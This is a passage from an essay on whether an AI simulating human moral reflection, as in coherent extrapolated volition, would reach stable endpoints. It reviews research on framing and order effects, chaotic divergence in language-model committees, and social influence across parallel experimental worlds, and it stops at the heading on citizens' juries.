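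These are mostly judgments people made partway through, and someone who rated Switch first did so before knowing which cases would follow. Participants' later answers about general principles are the closest thing to a final view. In 2012, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect: 62% accepted it after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, no detectable difference. The choice of cases still had some influence, since 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop thought it better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way, against 22% of those who had seen Push. Overall, there is good evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes the principles people hold afterwards.

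### How often framing changes a moral judgment

Demaree-Cotton argues that most moral judgments stay the same when the frame changes, a term she uses for order as well as wording. In one experiment she discusses, a seller lies to a buyer about a faulty car. When people read about a stranger first and a friend last, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend. In the reverse order, 66% did. She takes the 22-point difference as the chance that a random participant would have answered differently in the other order. That chance averages about 20% across the significant effects in her table, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

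The 20% may be too low, because comparing two groups reveals only the net change. If a new wording moves 30 people in a hundred from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the groups differ by 20 points even though 40 people changed their answer. McDonald and colleagues criticise the 80% figure for hiding differences between people in this way. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that finding out how many people change requires testing the same person under both frames.

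Demaree-Cotton's average could also be too high. It leaves out a dozen comparisons in which researchers found no significant effect, and counting those as zero would lower it to about 14%. Most of the cases are also strange dilemmas with no obvious answer. She expects people's judgments to be more stable on everyday questions about which they have strong opinions. That seems right, but much of an extrapolation would probably deal with hard questions.

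*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out that framing can change how strongly someone holds a view without reversing it. This matters for extrapolated volition because Yudkowsky wanted the strength of people's views to count as well as the number of people who hold them.

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wording (lives saved) with negative wording (lives lost). The average effect was *d* = 0.50. Journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.22. If opinion is split evenly under one wording and attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would move the split to about 69–31 under the other wording, and 0.22 would move it to about 59–41. So the effect is real but probably modest on average. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts the solid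 record of framing research with the many failed replications of priming, the idea that barely noticeable cues influence judgments.

People's answers also vary when the order and framing stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Each person saw them in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. People who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their view accounted for only about a fifth of these reversals, so few of them look like considered changes of mind. Random changes like these largely cancel out when an experimenter compares two large groups, so Demaree-Cotton's 20% doesn't include them. An AI that ran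 Fred's reflection twice might get both random variation and the effects of order and framing.

### Language models

Experimenters can give a language model each version of a question in a fresh conversation. This is much closer to rerunning a simulated Fred from the same starting state than asking a person both versions, because experimenters can't make the person forget the first one.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each one in several ways and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. The models disagreed with themselves 8.3% of the time when nothing changed, which is the baseline for judging the other figures:

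| Change | Share of verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small irrelevant edits | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |

Irrelevant edits therefore flipped no more verdicts than chance would, while the other changes flipped nearly a quarter. The third row, which comes from a smaller sample of 100 stories, is the most relevant to reflection because giving reasons before deciding is roughly what we would want a simulated Fred to do. Models built to reason at length before answering did not do much better, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped in a similar test.

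Some of this instability may come from how researchers ask for the answer. A yes-or-no question mixes up the model's opinion, the word "yes" and the place where that word appears on the page. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten newer models in a total of 1.35 million trials. He asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and he varied which answer he printed first. Let *d₁* be the model's pull towards the word "yes" when "yes" comes first, and *d₂* its pull when "no" comes first. Both run from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Then:

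*d₁ = ½(d₁ − d₂) + ½(d₁ + d₂)*

The first term is the effect of position and the second is the effect of the word. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, *d₁* was −0.91, made up of −0.21 for position and −0.70 for the word. It tended to answer "no" both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Other models were biased towards a verdict rather than a word. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off had almost no preference for either word, but a strong preference (+0.42) for the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it.

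When Huang asked for numerical ratings instead, the models were much more consistent. Their ratings typically differed by about 0.14 between equivalent versions of the question, on a scale from −1 to +1. The dilemmas ranked similarly when the models answered in their own words and a second model classified the answers. So an AI that asked each simulated Fred a single yes-or-no question at the end of his run could report a spread of answers that came mainly from how it asked the question.

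Other tests have found the models fairly consistent. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models with reasoning on and off. The models gave the same verdict on two paraphrases of a scenario 90% to 100% of the time, though Madur tested only ten pairs. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. However, some of the models did very little reasoning even when it was on, and one averaged only 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer.

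The evidence on order is also mixed. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), the closest parallel to the experiments on philosophers, shuffling a series of cases about which patient should receive a kidney made no clear difference to the models' priorities. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the two options flipped 14.3% of one model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas. Training the model on moral arguments that it had scored itself reduced this to 6.6%, but increased how often it accepted the user's framing of a problem from 5.2% to 7.5%.

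These results bear on simulated human reflection mainly if a language model does the simulating. The model's bias toward the word "no" could then end up in Fred's extrapolated values even if Fred doesn't share it. A model that never changed its answer would also simulate Fred poorly if he would sometimes have changed his. *TPvG* (2026) compared models with people on a task where the player can keep money at the cost of harm to somebody else. Both kept more when they made a series of decisions with feedback than when they decided once, but they behaved differently within the series. Models can therefore reproduce a broad human pattern and still be wrong about the course of a person's deliberation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether framing and order effects are generally larger in models than in people.

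### Ten judgments in a row

Even modest instability adds up over a long reflection. Suppose a run contains ten judgments, and each has a 20% chance of departing from Fred's usual answer. If the judgments are independent, a run gives all ten usual answers only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The most common number of departures is two. Fred's usual set of answers is still at least four times as likely as any other particular set.

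The result depends heavily on the departure rate. With a 10% chance of departure per judgment, all ten judgments come out as usual in 35% of runs, and with a 5% chance, in 60%. Demaree-Cotton's 20% is the chance that switching to the other frame would change the answer. An AI that chose between two frames at random would use each one half the time, so its average departure rate would be nearer 10%.

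An average can also hide differences between questions. Suppose four of the ten are toss-ups and Fred always answers the other six the same way. The average departure rate is still 20%, and each possible set of answers now turns up in only one run in 16. But there are just 16 possible endpoints instead of 1,024, and they all agree on six questions. Real judgments seem to be similarly uneven. Order changed judgments about Switch far more than judgments about Push, and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study the models' verdicts flipped 54% of the time when they had originally blamed nobody, but only 9% when they had blamed the other party.

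Whether the departures are independent matters even more. An average departure rate of 20% is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 80% of runs matching Fred's usual answers on all ten judgments. The share is 80% if one early accident changes all ten judgments together, because 20% of runs then have ten departures and the rest have none. It is 0% if every run has exactly two departures, in varying places.

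The experiment that repeated six dilemmas after a week allows a rough test. The middle column below shows how many people reversed their judgment on each number of dilemmas. The last column shows what independence would predict from the reversal rate of each dilemma:

| Dilemmas reversed | Observed | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
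| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

Treating the reversals as independent fits quite well, though some people may be steadier than others. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, the reversals had generally not lasted, and a judgment that had flipped once was more likely to flip again. People seem to have been wavering on particular questions more than settling into new views.

But the six dilemmas were separate problems, so people didn't have to build on their earlier answers, as Fred would in a long reflection. If he had a 50% chance of later correcting each departure from his usual answers, the departure rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the share of runs with no departures would rise from 11% to 35%. If he instead treated an early departure as settled and reasoned from it, it could change many later conclusions. The philosophers' ratings of Switch suggest that they built on earlier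 answers to some extent, since they matched it to the case they had just judged. Their answers about general principles suggest that this influence may not extend very far.

None of these short experiments involved long reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants spent a minute or two on each case. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's two-week study, fewer than half the participants thought about or discussed any of the dilemmas between sessions. Someone who spent years on a moral question would have more chances to notice a mistake, but by the time they noticed it, they would also have drawn more conclusions from it.

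## How small differences grow during deliberation

One early departure from Fred's usual answers could change a single judgment or all ten, depending on whether his later thinking shrinks the difference or enlarges it. A process has *sensitive dependence* when very small differences between two runs of it grow over time. Two simulations of Fred that differed only in a comma, or in the last digit of a rounded number, could then end up with quite different views.

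The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the average rate at which a small gap grows. If *D(0)* is the gap at the start, the gap after *t* steps is roughly:

*D(t) = D(0) · e^(λt)*

The gap grows if λ is positive and shrinks if λ is negative. With λ = 0.1, it doubles about every seven steps and is about 1,100 times its original size after 70. With λ = −0.1, it shrinks by the same factor over the same number of steps. The formula only works while the gap is small, because there is a limit to how far apart two sets of views can be.

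### Unpredictable paths and multiple endpoints

Sensitive dependence is different from having several endpoints. *Basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the difficulty of predicting a system's path from the difficulty of predicting its final state. One of its examples is a particle that moves with friction in a landscape with two valleys and always comes to rest at the bottom of one of them. Each resting place is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin. The motion is smooth and never chaotic, but two particles that start on opposite sides of the boundary between the basins end in different valleys, however close together they started.

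The path of deliberation can also fluctuate without changing the result. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), researchers made models answer at many points during their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed about three times per problem and soon changed back each time.

A single language model can show both kinds of behaviour. Normally a model picks one token, adds it to the text and uses the longer text as its next input. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, instead fed back a weighted average of all the possible next tokens, which makes the process smooth enough to analyse mathematically. The output wandered chaotically under some settings and settled into repeating text under others. The repeating text depended on the starting point, even with identical settings. One start led to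 endless repetitions of "is it" and another to paragraphs beginning "The existence". Both patterns were stable, so small disturbances died away.

An AI that measured a large exponent for Fred would know that his path was hard to predict, but not whether he had one endpoint or many.

### Committees that argue for twenty rounds

The most direct experiments on deliberation use groups of language models. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, set up committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The study used 12 questions, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. In every round, each agent read the case, a table of the committee's current positions and a window of 15 earlier arguments. It then wrote its own argument and divided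 its support among the three options.

To measure divergence, the researchers averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and compared these averages across runs. If one committee splits its support 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another splits it 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance between them is 0.14. The largest possible distance is 1.41. *D(t)* is the average distance over all pairs of runs in round *t*. The researchers estimated λ as the slope of the logarithm of *D(t)* from round 3 to round 20.

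To remove every source of chance, the researchers ran the first experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single processor with settings that forced it to do the same arithmetic each time. Exact reruns were identical. They then gave the committee 20 versions of each case: the original, ten reworded and nine reformatted. They checked by hand that the facts, numbers and options stayed the same. The runs still diverged on nearly all 12 questions, and the final recommendation often changed.

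Some of this variation existed before the discussion. When each agent judged the case once, without hearing from the others, the versions led to different decisions less often than after discussion on several of the most fragile questions, though not on all of them. Discussion therefore tended to increase the framing effect.

The second experiment used commercial models, which can give different replies to identical requests even at temperature 0, the setting that should always pick the most probable token. Here the researchers changed nothing between runs and repeated each committee design about 20 times. These are the slopes for one of the health questions, with the doubling times and growth they imply:

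| Committee | Slope | Rounds for the gap to double | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31.4 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 12.8 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7.3 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 13.4 | 2.4 times |

The gap doubles about every 7.3 rounds at the steepest slope, while at the shallowest it would take longer than the whole discussion to double. Assigning roles, such as a chair or a defender of rights, raised the slope when all five agents used the same model but lowered it when they used different ones, so more variety does not always make a committee less stable.

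These slopes are weaker evidence of sensitive dependence than the first experiment. New noise can enter with every reply, so the gap could grow even if the discussion did not amplify it. A positive slope also shows only that the gap grew, and a fivefold rise over 17 rounds need not be exponential. Shimao and colleagues call their slopes operational indices of instability, say they have not proved chaos in the mathematical sense, and do not claim that all such committees are unstable.

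Two changes reduced the divergence. Cutting the window of earlier arguments from 15 to 3 lowered the slope on all four questions tested, and cutting it to one lowered it on both questions tested. This suggests that differences grow partly because the agents keep rereading and answering their own recent arguments. Removing the instructions for the chair, who pulls the discussion together, also lowered the slope on five questions, although the evidence was clear on only two.

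A short memory would make runs agree more, but we want to know what Fred would think after hearing more arguments, and runs in which he forgets most of them wouldn't help much with that.

### Where two runs part

In language models, the gap usually opens in a jump rather than widening steadily as the exponential formula suggests. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that encode a prompt and followed a small reasoning model as it wrote out its chain of thought. At first, the changed and unchanged copies wrote identical text. The only difference was in the model's internal state, and it sometimes shrank. Then the copies produced different tokens, each continued from its own text, and they quickly separated. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern. Exponential curves fitted it poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also counted the tokens written before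 the first difference.

They then limited how far back the model could read. With a window of one token the copies never diverged, and with a very short window they diverged almost at once. With a medium window they stayed together, because the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any words. With a long window they diverged again, but later than with the very short one. So a shorter memory doesn't always make a model more stable, although it did in the committees. Jaca and colleagues regard their results as signs of chaos. But they followed the written reasoning of only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

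Ordinary rounding can cause the same kind of jump. Computers round after each addition, so *(a + b) + c* can differ slightly from *a + (b + c)*, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the hardware handles together). The models always chose the most probable token. One pair of runs diverged at a token where "know" was more probable than "have" in the first run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less probable in the second (46.64% to 46.65%).

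On a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy varied across the 12 combinations with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero when Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which have much smaller rounding errors. On a larger, easier set of problems, the model's answers still varied in length by about 2,800 tokens with 16-bit numbers, but its accuracy varied by only 1 point. Individual answers may have changed more than this, because gains and losses cancel out in an average. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), only about 41% of a small model's outputs stayed identical after a switch between two 16-bit formats.

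If runs separate where the two leading tokens have similar scores, disturbing a model should affect its output much more at these near-ties than elsewhere. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this on a five-agent committee choosing how to finance health care. They replayed a discussion exactly, nudged the model's internal state at one token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at near-ties, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was clearly ahead.

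The 604 changes amount to about 12% of trials, but that figure mixes nudges of very different sizes, including trials with no nudge at all. Separating the sizes gives a clearer picture:

| Size of nudge, as a share of the internal state | Trials at near-ties | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 0% |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 3,200 | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 640 | 20% |
| 1 | 640 | 52% |

More than half of the 604 changes came from nudges as large as the internal state itself, far larger than rounding errors. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe the nudges as stress tests and do not use them to estimate how often such changes happen in practice. The contrast between near-ties and clear choices still looks solid, because it also appeared with a smaller model, on five other policy questions, and when they tested only meaningful words instead of punctuation.

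They then followed 15 of the changes at near-ties to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all 15, but only four led to a change in the committee's preferences or decision, and three of those ended in a different final decision. The researchers selected these cases, so three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a changed word changes the outcome. They also had no comparison with a single model working alone, and so could not show that discussion made the changes matter more. Still, most of the altered texts led back to the same decision. (An AI might also save computation by starting new runs at near-ties.)

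### When deliberation corrects itself

Reasoning models can be very good at recovering from a disturbance. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine of them partway through problems they had already solved, inserting text such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model finished the problem eight times after each interruption, and in most cases a majority of the eight answers were correct for nearly every problem. Early interruptions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

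Recovery took extra computation. A wrong step lengthened the remaining reasoning by about 40% to 70%, averaged across models, and an irrelevant paragraph more than tripled its length. Expressions of doubt seemed to help. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning, most of the doubt disappeared, and the original model then reasoned more briefly and made more mistakes. Adding "Wait" after an early, irrelevant train of thought raised the recovery rate on logic problems by about 20 percentage points.

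The disturbance in these experiments happened once. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026), researchers instead suppressed one word of a maths problem the whole time the model was answering. They used only problems where they had found a word they classed as inert, and the final answer changed in 23.0% of cases. A difference that lasts throughout a run, such as the wording of the question given to Fred, may therefore be harder to correct than a passing distraction.

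There is some evidence that runs can appear to disagree because they were stopped too soon. Jones gave three reasoning models 256 school maths problems, changing only the batch size, and between 10% and 22% of the answers changed under ordinary sampling. In all 132 of these cases at least one run had hit a length limit, and none of the 477 answers changed where both runs finished. But when Jones nearly tripled the reasoning limit for one model, 17.2% of its answers still changed on a smaller set of problems, and he cautions that the tests do not establish the rate for completed reasoning.

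Other deliberation may settle down because each participant keeps returning to a view of their own. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three models diagnose diseases from symptoms over several rounds. They described each agent's opinion *x* with this equation, where *y* is the opinion of the neighbour it hears from and *b* is a hidden belief of its own, called its anchor:

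*new x = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b)*

The average fitted value of β was about a third, so each agent moved about a third of the way towards its anchor in every round, in addition to any movement towards its neighbour. If the anchors stay fixed and α is not too large, a gap between two runs shrinks by at least a third per round. After five rounds it would be about an eighth of its original size, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.4.

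The equation predicted new discussions fairly well for Llama-3.1-70B, explaining 44% of the variation in how opinions moved. It explained 8% for a second model and did worse than guessing the average for a third. Pokharel and Dantu do not test for sensitive dependence. An equation of this form rules it out at these values, so their work is evidence against sensitive dependence only where the equation fits. Even there, a change of wording could give the agents different anchors, and the discussions would then settle smoothly but in different places, like the particle that comes to rest in one valley or the other.

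All the evidence for recovery comes from problems with right answers. A model that has made an arithmetic mistake can detect an inconsistency, but Fred may have none to find. In List's example of national service, both orders of reflection lead to a consistent position, so if Fred started from one accidental commitment, he could check his reasoning forever without finding a mistake. I expect moral reflection to correct factual and logical errors much better than it corrects accidental commitments.

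### What extra accuracy buys

Suppose a forecast of Fred's views is useful until the gap between the forecast and the real course reaches some size *Δ*. Rearranging the growth formula gives the number of steps this takes:

*T = ln(Δ / D(0)) / λ*

Making the starting gap ten times smaller adds 2.3/λ steps to the time it takes to grow to a given size, however small the gap already was. At the steepest committee slope, 0.0947, each extra digit of accuracy therefore adds about 24 rounds. If that slope held indefinitely, a starting gap of one thousandth would reach 0.1 after 49 rounds, one millionth after 122, and one billionth after 195.

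Rounding errors grew the same way in Jones's loops. He ran each loop twice, changing only which other calculations the processor handled alongside it. The two runs separated by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at close to the step their exponents predicted, but stayed together for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 repeating loops. A typical chaotic loop in one of his scans had an exponent of about 0.30 per step, so each digit of precision delays the separation by fewer than eight steps. The 64-bit numbers he used hold about 16 digits, enough for roughly 100 steps. Doubling the number of digits would add only about 120 more.

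Adding digits of precision to arithmetic takes fairly little extra computation, so computing limits alone wouldn't rule out a long, exact calculation. Getting more precise information about Fred is much harder. To forecast twice as far ahead, an AI would need about twice as many accurate digits about his brain, everything he was going to read, and everyone he was going to meet. Chance events during the forecast period, such as the quantum events Yudkowsky mentions, would also create new differences that no amount of initial accuracy could prevent.

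The AI could avoid this problem by declaring that the simulated Fred is the one that counts and making the simulation perfectly repeatable. But the committees in the first experiment by Shimao and colleagues were also perfectly repeatable, and a formatting change could still alter their decisions.

For extrapolation, the endpoint matters more than the path, and greater accuracy can help even less in predicting it. Let *ε* be the error in the starting state. The share of starting states whose endpoint is uncertain is roughly proportional to *ε^u*, where *u* is called the uncertainty exponent. If the boundary between two basins is smooth, *u* is 1, and making the error ten times smaller makes this share ten times smaller too. If the boundary is fractal, meaning that it stays jagged however closely you look, *u* is less than 1. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled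 Chialvo neurons* (2025) describes a model of coupled neurons in which the error must be about 400,000 times smaller to make the share ten times smaller. Nobody seems to have measured *u* for human reflection.

Sampling many runs avoids most of this difficulty. Daza and colleagues compare four systems that each have two endpoints, with half of the starting states leading to each. The two groups of starting states, called basins, are separate in one system and thoroughly mixed in another, so the endpoint of a particular start is far harder to predict in some systems than in others. But a random sample of the same number of starts would reveal the even split equally well in all four.

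An AI estimating Fred's range of endpoints can therefore tolerate errors that would ruin a forecast of any single course, provided that they don't systematically favour one endpoint. The starting states should vary about as much as the AI's real uncertainty about Fred, and should also cover arbitrary choices such as the wording of the arguments. If they vary less, the runs could miss some of his endpoints, and if they vary much more, some of the runs will no longer represent Fred.

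## Why many people in one run do not replace many runs

An AI that extrapolates humanity would simulate billions of people in each run, which looks like a large sample. If accidents affect where Fred ends up, they affect everyone else too, but their effects might cancel out across the population, in which case one run would be enough.

Yudkowsky hoped that a population would be easier to predict than a person. His example was a forecast, made with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree. He also guessed that people's volitions are more likely to converge when the need for something is more obvious.

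The example works if people's answers are independent, meaning that one person's answer carries no information about anyone else's. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of agreeing. Among *M* people, the share who agree has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / *M*). This is 40 percentage points for one person, 0.4 points for 10,000 people, and less than a thousandth of a point for eight billion. A 99% interval extends about 2.58 standard deviations either side of the average, so with about 2,650 people there is a 99% chance that the share falls between 78% and 82%.

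The people in a run of coherent extrapolated volition talk to one another, so their answers are not independent. If a persuasive speaker finds an audience early in one run and not in another, millions of answers in the first run could shift in the same direction. Adding more people who listen to the same speaker does not cancel out the shift.

### Errors that people share

Let *p* be the chance that a random person in a random run agrees, and let *r* be the correlation between the answers of two people in the same run. Their answers are independent if *r* is 0, and everyone in a run gives the same answer if *r* is 1, though that answer may differ between runs.

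Count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. Each answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and any two answers from the same run have covariance *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total number of yeses is the sum of *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *M*² gives the variance of the share in one run, and averaging over *N* independent runs divides it by *N*:

*variance of the average share = p(1 − p)[1 + (M − 1)r] / (NM)*

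When *M* is very large, this is almost exactly *p*(1 − *p*)*r* / *N*. The number of people has dropped out, and only more runs can reduce the variance further. With *p* at 0.8, the share in a single run has these standard deviations, in percentage points:

| People in the run | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 12.7 |
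| 8 billion | 0.0004 | 4.0 | 12.6 |

Yudkowsky was right that a population is easier to predict than a person, since 12.6 points is much less than 40. But most of the improvement comes from the first hundred people. A single run can't give more information about the average than 1/*r* independent people would, so at *r* = 0.1, simulating eight billion people in one run gives only as much information as ten independent people.

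The correlation *r* reflects only shared accidents that the AI can't foresee. A decisive argument that everyone is certain to meet in every run changes *p* but not *r*.

A single run could contain many independent histories if its people lived in separate communities that never influenced one another. With *r* at 0.1 inside each community and about 266 large communities, the overall share would fall within 2 percentage points of its average in 99% of such runs. But people in separate communities would not have grown up together in the sense Yudkowsky intended, and the communities would have to start out alike to count as repetitions of the same history.

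### Parallel worlds

Human history has happened only once, so nobody can measure *r* for humanity directly. But experimenters can start several small societies from the same position and see how far apart they end up.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with music. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

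The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of all downloads and averaged the difference between every pair of worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the people who had chosen independently into two random groups and measured the same difference between the groups. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the random groups did, and the difference was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Better information about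 the songs or the listeners would not have removed this variation, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners.

Songs are a matter of taste, and people on a music site may be happy to follow the crowd. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, studied something closer to moral and political reflection. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They divided the participants among ten worlds. In eight, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, but not by how much. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

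On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For example, Democrats mostly supported a statement about student character in one world while Republicans opposed it, and the parties took the opposite sides in four other worlds. Across all pairs of worlds and all statements, the two worlds differed over which party was more favourable 49% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses differ. (The count of 13 presumably includes only the clearer reversals, because 13 statements alone could not produce a rate that high.)

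The first ten people to answer had a lot of influence. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without influence correlated less strongly with that later gap. Macy and colleagues give this weaker correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, perhaps because 0.18 is the square of 0.43.

These results allow a rough estimate of *r*. The gap between the parties averaged about 25 points in the worlds with influence. Suppose each party is the more supportive one in half of those worlds, and both parties move equally far from an even split. Support among Democrats is then 62.5% in half the worlds and 37.5% in the other half, a variance of about 0.016. Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25, gives an *r* of about 0.06 for two members of the same party. So the value of 0.1 in the table is plausible, at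 least for obscure questions with party labels.

Under the same assumptions, the positions of two people from opposite parties have a correlation of about −0.06, and total support stays at 50% in every world. An AI that recorded only the total would find no difference between the worlds, even though the parties had swapped sides.

Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few existing opinions, so these reversals probably overstate what would happen on familiar issues. They ran a second version with 2,310 people, who competed to predict which party would agree with each statement. Before predicting, participants chose the most plausible explanation for their party's position. Social influence was weaker, and the worlds without influence now predicted the results better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers think the explanation task drew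 people's attention to the statements. If so, careful reflection might lower *r*, although it would also give people more time to influence each other.

### When a crowd corrects itself

Social influence leads to several possible results only in some cases. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some groups recover from an accidental early lead and others don't. In their model, people choose one after another between options A and B, and the probability that the next person picks A depends on the share who have picked it so far. That share eventually settles, but where it settles can depend on chance, even if everyone has the same information about how the group behaves.

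Two quantities matter most. The first is the difference in appeal, which is how much more likely people are to choose B than A when the two are equally popular. The second is the jump in A's chance of being chosen when it moves from just behind B to just ahead. If the jump is larger than the difference in appeal, A can keep a lead forever even though it is less appealing.

Suppose people choose A 35% of the time when it is behind, 45% when it is level and 55% when it is ahead. B's advantage in appeal is 10 points when the options are level, but A's share jumps 20 points between being behind and being ahead, so A can win. From a tie, the chance that A takes the lead and never loses it is 0.45 × (1 − 0.45/0.55), or about 0.08. The same chance for B is 0.55 × (1 − 0.35/0.65), or about 0.25. If neither happens, the options tie again and the process starts over. A therefore ends up ahead in about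 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.25), or 24%, of runs.

With eight billion people, a run of this process ends very close to either 55% or 35% for A. An AI that ran it once and treated the people as independent would report a tiny margin of error and have no sign that the other result was possible.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested their condition on 57 questions from three earlier experiments, including the one on political statements. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where the jump exceeded the difference in appeal, but on only 5 of the 26 where it did not. The other two questions had too little data. The researchers estimated the jumps from the same data they were trying to explain, but a more limited test on separate data gave broadly similar results.

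One of those experiments is encouraging for Yudkowsky's hope. Participants answered seven questions, mostly about taste, such as which of two pieces of art they preferred. The experimenters gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10 and then let 3,500 people choose. The false lead disappeared on all seven questions.

The model also gives some support to his guess about obvious needs. If 80% of people would choose B when the options are level, the difference in appeal is 60 points. The jump can then be at most 40 points, because A's chances can't fall below zero, and that is too small to keep A ahead. A very strong influence that grows gradually with popularity could still keep A ahead. Also, 80% agreement at the end of a run does not mean that 80% would have agreed without following one another.

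Individual unpredictability can also make a crowd more predictable. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) begins with an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. A hundred people are deciding whether to riot. The first will riot even if nobody else does, the second will join once one other person is rioting, the third needs two others, and so on, so everyone joins in. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though the rest of the crowd is unchanged.

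Macy and Evtushenko then let people act against their own thresholds about 3% of the time on average. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds varied around an average of 25. Without these errors, about a quarter of the groups mobilized almost fully and the rest stalled, but with them practically every group mobilized fully within 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed ten steps, while groups of ten stayed hard to predict. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who acts early by mistake and restarts a stalled mobilization.

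In this case, a larger population does make runs agree more. The formula is still correct, but *r* falls as the group grows, because the errors push every group towards the same result. In groups with too few people willing to start, however, the same errors made the outcome less predictable, because they set off some groups and not others.

### Citizens' juries

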